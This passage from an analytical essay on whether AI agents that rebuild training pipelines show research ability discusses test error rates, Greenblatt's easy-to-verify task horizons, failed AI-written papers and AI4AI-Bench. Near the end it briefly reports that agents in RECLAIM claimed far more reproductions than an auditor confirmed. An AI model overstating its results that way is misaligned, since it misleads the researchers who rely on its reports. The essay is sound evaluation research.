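Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct submissions (r) and accept 20% of faulty ones (a). A model that is correct 57% of the time then scores 60%. The score is almost right because the two errors nearly cancel, but about one in seven accepted submissions is faulty. Near the top of the scale, the errors no longer cancel. A model that improves from 95% correct to 100% moves only from 86.5% to 90%, so the tests hold the score down and make the benchmark appear saturated.

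Designers can estimate r by running the tests on several correct implementations by different programmers. The reference implementation can't be used for this because it passes its own tests by design. To estimate a, designers can plant bugs, as Feng and colleagues did. Engineers should also read some passing submissions, because planted bugs include only the mistakes that somebody thought of. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting how many wrong patches a check catches and how many correct ones it keeps, along with unresolved cases and the cost of checking.

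Such an audit needs a fair number of examples. If 20 correct implementations all pass, r could still be as high as about 14%.

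## What success would show about engineering and research

Even if an agent passed a well-audited rebuilding benchmark almost every time, researchers would still disagree about what the score meant, because rebuilding a training pipeline takes a lot of skilled labour but leaves out most of the choices people think of as research.

### Why it could matter a great deal

Much of the work in machine-learning research is implementation. A researcher who wants to compare a new training method with four older ones has to get all five running on the same data and at the same model size, and may find no usable code for some of them. This is slow even for specialists. In PaperBench, the best attempts by human participants scored only 41.4% after 48 hours. An agent that did this work reliably would let researchers run more comparisons and let other groups check a surprising result before building on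 it.

The effect on the pace of research depends on how much of the time goes into implementation. If that share is f, and agents make this part k times faster, a whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k).

In a hypothetical project where implementation takes half the time, agents that do it ten times faster would make the whole project 1.8 times faster. Even instant implementation would only make it twice as fast, because the researcher still has to choose the experiment, wait for the GPUs and interpret the results. This calculation may understate the benefit, since it assumes people would keep doing the same projects. A group that could have any published method rebuilt overnight might test ideas that it now dismisses as too much work.

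### Why it could show little

The specification contains the idea, the design of the experiment, and often the expected result. An agent that knows the expected result can keep looking for the bug if its own result differs, but a researcher trying a new idea doesn't have one to compare against and has to decide how many more days to spend on something that may not work.

A high score may also reflect how AI companies train their models. METR (2026) pointed out that any task a program can grade can also serve as an environment for reinforcement learning. Gradable tasks must therefore be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability, and such tasks are hard to make. METR also lists ways in which its benchmarks differ from real work, such as how much a task depends on prior knowledge of a codebase and how clearly the goal is defined. A rebuilding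 benchmark is easier in both respects because the AI system starts with an empty folder and a written specification.

### Tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas

Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, gives an account of AI progress that is compatible with both views. Greenblatt, who had been trying to automate safety experiments with agents, argues that AI systems can complete far longer tasks when the tasks are in software engineering (SWE), are easy and cheap to check, and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

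His explanation is that the agent can write its own tests and then spend a very long time improving its solution against them. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. For this to work, good tests must be fairly easy to write and run, a failed test must show what needs fixing, and the agent must be able to improve the program a little at a time. Tests that are easy to run also help the company that trains the model, because it can use them as rewards.

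A simple model, which is not Greenblatt's, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake for every hour that the task would take a person, at random, and repairs a share r of its mistakes. It has an even chance of finishing without an unrepaired mistake if the task is

T = ln 2 / (1 − r)

hours long. An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes has a horizon of about 7 hours. At 99% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9% it is 693 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Small gains in the ability to notice and fix errors can therefore lengthen the horizon enormously. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems have already reached this stage on easily checked tasks, so that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last.

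In the same model, an agent's 90% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 90% of the time, is about 15% of its 50% horizon. Greenblatt expects a much wider gap. He predicted that at the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be hours or days. He notes that success depends more on which task the agent gets than on luck within a task, so an agent may complete an enormous project and fail at a much smaller one.

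### Greenblatt's estimates and his own trials

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, given a good scaffold and a budget similar to a human's cost. That is about 20 times his estimate of their horizon on METR's suite of tasks. He had previously expected a factor of only 4, and now considers well over 100 plausible. He thinks their horizon on tasks randomly chosen from AI companies' internal work is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that the models' horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked tasks than on an AI company's ordinary work.

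These are one person's judgements, based on demonstrations rather than systematic measurement. The demonstrations include a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own and then-unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI, probably the MirrorCode results.

They also include trials that Greenblatt ran with a scaffold he wrote. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would each take a person 3 to 30 years, and judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. One resulting program came close to or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt had spent one or two hours writing guidance, and he sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going, to work on the measures that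 counted, or to clean up their code.

The agents made much less progress on a task from AI research, where they had to improve something that people had already optimised well. Their progress was equivalent to what a strong professional could do in between a few days and a little over a week. They mostly made small adjustments, chose poorly among possible ideas, and wasted time waiting for runs to finish. This task was also easy to check, so the contrast suggests that tests alone are not enough when progress depends on finding good ideas.

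Greenblatt does not describe the tasks, so outsiders cannot check his estimates, and one research task is a small sample. His experience with smaller safety projects was more encouraging. The agents completed fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He often made up for their poor judgement by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would.

Greenblatt concludes that only a modest part of current AI research belongs in his category. That part includes implementing an experiment or architecture from a precise specification, which is close to rebuilding a training pipeline. He expects very strong performance on such tasks to speed up research moderately until companies run into some other limit. But he also thinks much current progress comes from fairly unremarkable research, so fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still make a large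 difference. Partly for such reasons, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

### Which parts of a training pipeline belong in the category

Greenblatt includes such implementation work on the assumption that the agent can check its code, at small scale, against a simple version known to be correct. An agent that rebuilds a pipeline from a paper has no such version. The grader may be able to compare every layer with the reference implementation, but the agent can't see the results, so it can't use them to find its mistakes.

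Greenblatt puts tasks like this in a separate group, in which a company can easily check the results for training or evaluation but the agent cannot easily check them itself. He thinks performance drops much more from fully checkable tasks to this group than from this group to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, strong results on MirrorCode, where agents can run the original program, are a poor guide to how well agents can rebuild code from a paper alone.

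The table considers what an agent could check for itself with only a good specification and a modest computer.

| Part of the pipeline | A check the agent can run | Does it belong in Greenblatt's category? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Encode sample texts and compare the integers | Yes, if the specification includes samples |
| Data filtering | Count and inspect the documents that remain | Only if the specification states the rules exactly |
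| Model and loss | Work through tiny inputs by hand, or change a later token | Mostly, though details that the specification omits stay uncertain |
| Optimiser | Calculate a few updates for one parameter | Yes |
| Training loop and checkpoints | Compare an interrupted short run with an uninterrupted one | Yes, at small scale |
| Training on many GPUs | Compare a few steps with a run on one GPU | Correctness mostly does, but speed requires the real machine |
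| Evaluation | Score a public model that has known results | Yes, if such a model exists |
| Full training run | Repeat the run and compare the final losses | Only for small models |

Most of the pipeline belongs in the category if the specification is precise and the model is small. The specification supplies the ideas, so none of these parts requires a new one. A part falls outside the category if the specification leaves out a necessary detail or if checking the part takes a lot of compute. For example, an agent can't determine by testing which protein alignments DeepMind discarded if the paper describes the filter ambiguously.

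Greenblatt explicitly leaves out many improvements to full-scale training runs. Engineers have to run costly experiments to confirm them, and some of the changes affect what the model learns as well as how fast it trains. One example is letting parts of the system work with slightly outdated weights so that they don't have to wait for one another.

A benchmark designer can change how much of its work the agent is able to check. If the specification included ten sample inputs with their correct outputs, for example, the agent could easily check its loss function, and the task would then measure persistence and programming more than careful reading. Anyone reporting a score should therefore state what the agent could check while it worked.

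### Would a team of newcomers do as well?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that a horizon of months may overstate what agents can do. The commenter proposed a measure based on an unlimited supply of people, each of whom works on the project for only T hours before someone else takes over. The horizon would be the shortest T at which they could finish the project.

Reimplementation with tests and a reference program splits up very well under this definition. A newcomer can pick a failing test, run the reference to see what should happen, write the missing behaviour, and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. The reader thought people with a few days each could finish Greenblatt's projects this way, so the true horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year. Such a team would also make many mistakes in behaviour the tests did not cover and would write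 code that is hard to maintain, which is roughly how the agents' programs fail. Another commenter cited a critique according to which Claude's C compiler was more than 100,000 times slower than an ordinary one.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it fairly likely that the horizon would be a few days by this measure. He said he had assumed a budget of between 1% and 100% of what people would cost, not unlimited spending. He also argued that a short horizon of this kind could have large effects. If agents could match a team whose members each stay for one week, a company could put a great many agents on one project, which might speed up AI research a lot. A one-week horizon in the usual sense would have a much smaller effect. Agents may also become better than people at handing over work, since they can read long notes very quickly.

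The reader accepted that the effects could be large, but expected AI systems to speed up tasks that are easy to divide much more than other tasks, and expected people to stay closely involved for longer.

The objection seems right about gotree, which agents rebuilt while able to see about two-thirds of the tests. It fits a training pipeline less well. A newcomer could take over the tokeniser or the optimiser with a page of notes and a few unit tests, but a succession of newcomers would have no reason to look for a fault like OpenFold's missing templates, which causes no test to fail. Finding it requires understanding how the whole pipeline should behave and noticing that a normal-looking loss curve is slightly wrong. An agent that reliably found such faults would show an ability that the newcomers lack.

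### Good engineering and rejected papers

The clearest evidence that an AI system's engineering and research abilities can differ is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. An agent had to answer each question and write its own paper, which the original researchers then graded as they would a conference submission.

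One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other concerned how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Claude Opus 4.8, working in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days for each question, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 for model fees, separate GPU credits, and full internet access.

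The agents did the engineering without human help, except that Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one bug in the scaffold. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team, since 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' first approaches, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the work on tables, the agent tried six statistics drawn from the model's internal workings. When none helped, it concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage, which one of the original researchers called "a huge leap". In the work on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but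 settled on an approach after five.

Feedback did not fix the problems in either project. The agents asked another AI system to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, along with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run a different experiment. Both projects ended with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

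Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and some co-wrote the evaluation. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days, so it is unclear how well a person would have done. But the unspent budgets make it less likely that time was the main problem. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

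An agent could get a very high score on a rebuilding benchmark and still write papers like these. The agents made the wrong decisions about which experiments to run, at what scale, and for how long, and a rebuilding benchmark's specification would have included those details.

### Changing how a model learns

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower part of research, the improvement of training methods. It uses ten research codebases, whose methods range from supervised fine-tuning to pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. An agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to improve each method, and can run a quick approximate test as often as it likes. The graders then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent cannot reach. They run the original code under the same conditions for comparison.

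A score of 0.1 means that the agent matched the original method, and 1 means a theoretically perfect result. Above 0.1, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement over the original) / (largest possible improvement).

The pruning task uses average loss as its measure. The original method leaves a perplexity of 53.4, or a loss of 3.98. The best submissions reached a perplexity of 13.0, or a loss of 2.56. This loss is 36% lower than the original method's and gives a score of 0.42.

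Across 290 attempts by six combinations of model and scaffold, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, with 0.250. Some of these results are better than they look, because the top score is out of reach on tasks such as pruning, where it would require a loss of zero and so a model that predicts every word of a text with certainty. 124 attempts scored below the original method, but more than half of them scored at least 0.09, and each submission apparently had only one training run. Random variation between training runs could account for many of these near misses.

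The agents' engineering was mostly sound, since 271 of the 290 attempts produced a model that the evaluator could score. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the changes that agents made in 263 submissions. In 141, the agent changed only things like the length of training, the learning rate, or which checkpoint to keep. In the other 122, it also changed how the model learns, such as by changing the loss, the update rule or the training data. Those 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

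Stronger agents changed the learning method more often, so the difference does not prove that the change caused the improvement. One task also contributes a good deal to the difference. Its codebase trains a model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. Several agents instead generated puzzles, computed the best moves and trained the model to imitate them, which led to perfect scores. Without this task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Imitating a solver is an old idea, so the gain came from recognising that it would work here.

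Asking a model to reason longer led to more ambitious changes. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Some of the limitation may therefore come from a tendency to make safe changes, which better prompts or training could alter.

Engineering also directly helped research in the benchmark. In one task, agents had to combine 72 versions of an image-recognition model into a single better one. One agent rewrote the evaluation so that testing a combination took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used the faster version to compare five methods. That kind of tool-building is close to what a rebuilding benchmark measures. However, the accuracy gain on this task was modest. The most accurate submission reached 70.1%, compared with 68.6% for the original method.

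### How quickly such evidence goes out of date

Agents have improved so fast that any list of their failures may soon be misleading. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, while a measured ability doesn't go out of date in the same way because later models add to it. By this reasoning, the rejected papers show what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol could do in the summer of 2026 but are weak evidence about the models of 2027.

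Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, base their optimism partly on their own experiment. They gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, along with access to papers and computing tools, and told them to make correct and useful progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

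Most of this output is therefore unverified, and nobody yet knows how much of it is new. It is also mostly theory, where an agent can make progress without long training runs. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a stronger case, a result about the Riemann zeta function that Anthropic reported in August 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them, and an unreleased Claude model raised the figure to more than 66%. A staff member with no mathematical training left every mathematical choice to the model, and a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, later confirmed the argument.

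This result counts against the view that AI systems can only carry out other people's ideas. It also separates the two conditions in Greenblatt's category, because the work needed new ideas but a computer could check the finished proof. Machine-learning experiments have no equivalent of a proof assistant. A researcher who proposes a better optimiser has to train models to test it, and the results vary with the random seed. The zeta result may therefore be better evidence about research with exact checks than about the work that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

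A model's abilities don't expire, but people can withdraw their interpretation of its score, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. The same could happen to a high score on a rebuilding benchmark.

### What the AI companies report

The companies that build these systems have much better information about their use in research but publish little of it in a form that others can check. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the models' abilities and risks, does not mention this.

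Anthropic has published an index of how far it has automated its own research, and reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. It also reports finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two statements are compatible. If the 26% referred to researchers' time and Claude did that share instantly, the formula given earlier would yield a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The real effect could be smaller, because work that Claude leads under supervision can still take researchers' time, or larger, because the remaining work may also have become faster.

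### Results that would change minds

Success without the usual help should count as evidence even for people who think rebuilding shows little. The papers would have to be unpublished, so that no model could have seen the code, and the agents would have no reference to run and no target number. The tester could also falsify the main result in some of the papers. An agent whose result differed from the paper's would then have to decide whether its own code or the paper was wrong, and say how sure it was. Researchers often face that decision, and the agents in *RECLAIM* handled it poorly, claiming far more reproductions than the auditor confirmed. If agents learned to tell their own bugs from errors in a paper, it would be hard to dismiss rebuilding as transcription.

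People who expect large benefits should lower their estimates if success depends on tests that real projects lack, or if checking a rebuilt pipeline takes an expert nearly as long as writing one. A benchmark could measure checking time by giving researchers finished pipelines, some with planted faults, and recording how long they take to decide which ones to trust. If they typically took two days to check code that takes three days to write, the agent would save only a third of the time.

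An experiment could also test the dispute about newcomers. A tester could replace the agent with a fresh copy every hour, passing on only its code and notes, and compare the result with one long session. If the relay of copies did just as well, that would show that the task splits into small pieces, and its total length would be little evidence of the agent's ability to manage a long project. A relay of human engineers on the same task would show whether the agents are unusually good at handing over work.

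The most direct test would combine a rebuilding benchmark with the method of Kirgis and colleagues. For the same unpublished paper, some agents would get a full description of the experiments, others only the hypothesis, and the rest only the research question. On Greenblatt's account, agents should do well with the full description if the experiments are small and easy to check, and much worse once they have to choose the experiments themselves. If that gap shrank from one generation of models to the next, rising scores on rebuilding benchmarks would be a useful early sign of automated research. If rebuilding became nearly perfect but agents given only the question kept producing papers that experts rejected, the scores would mainly measure engineering.
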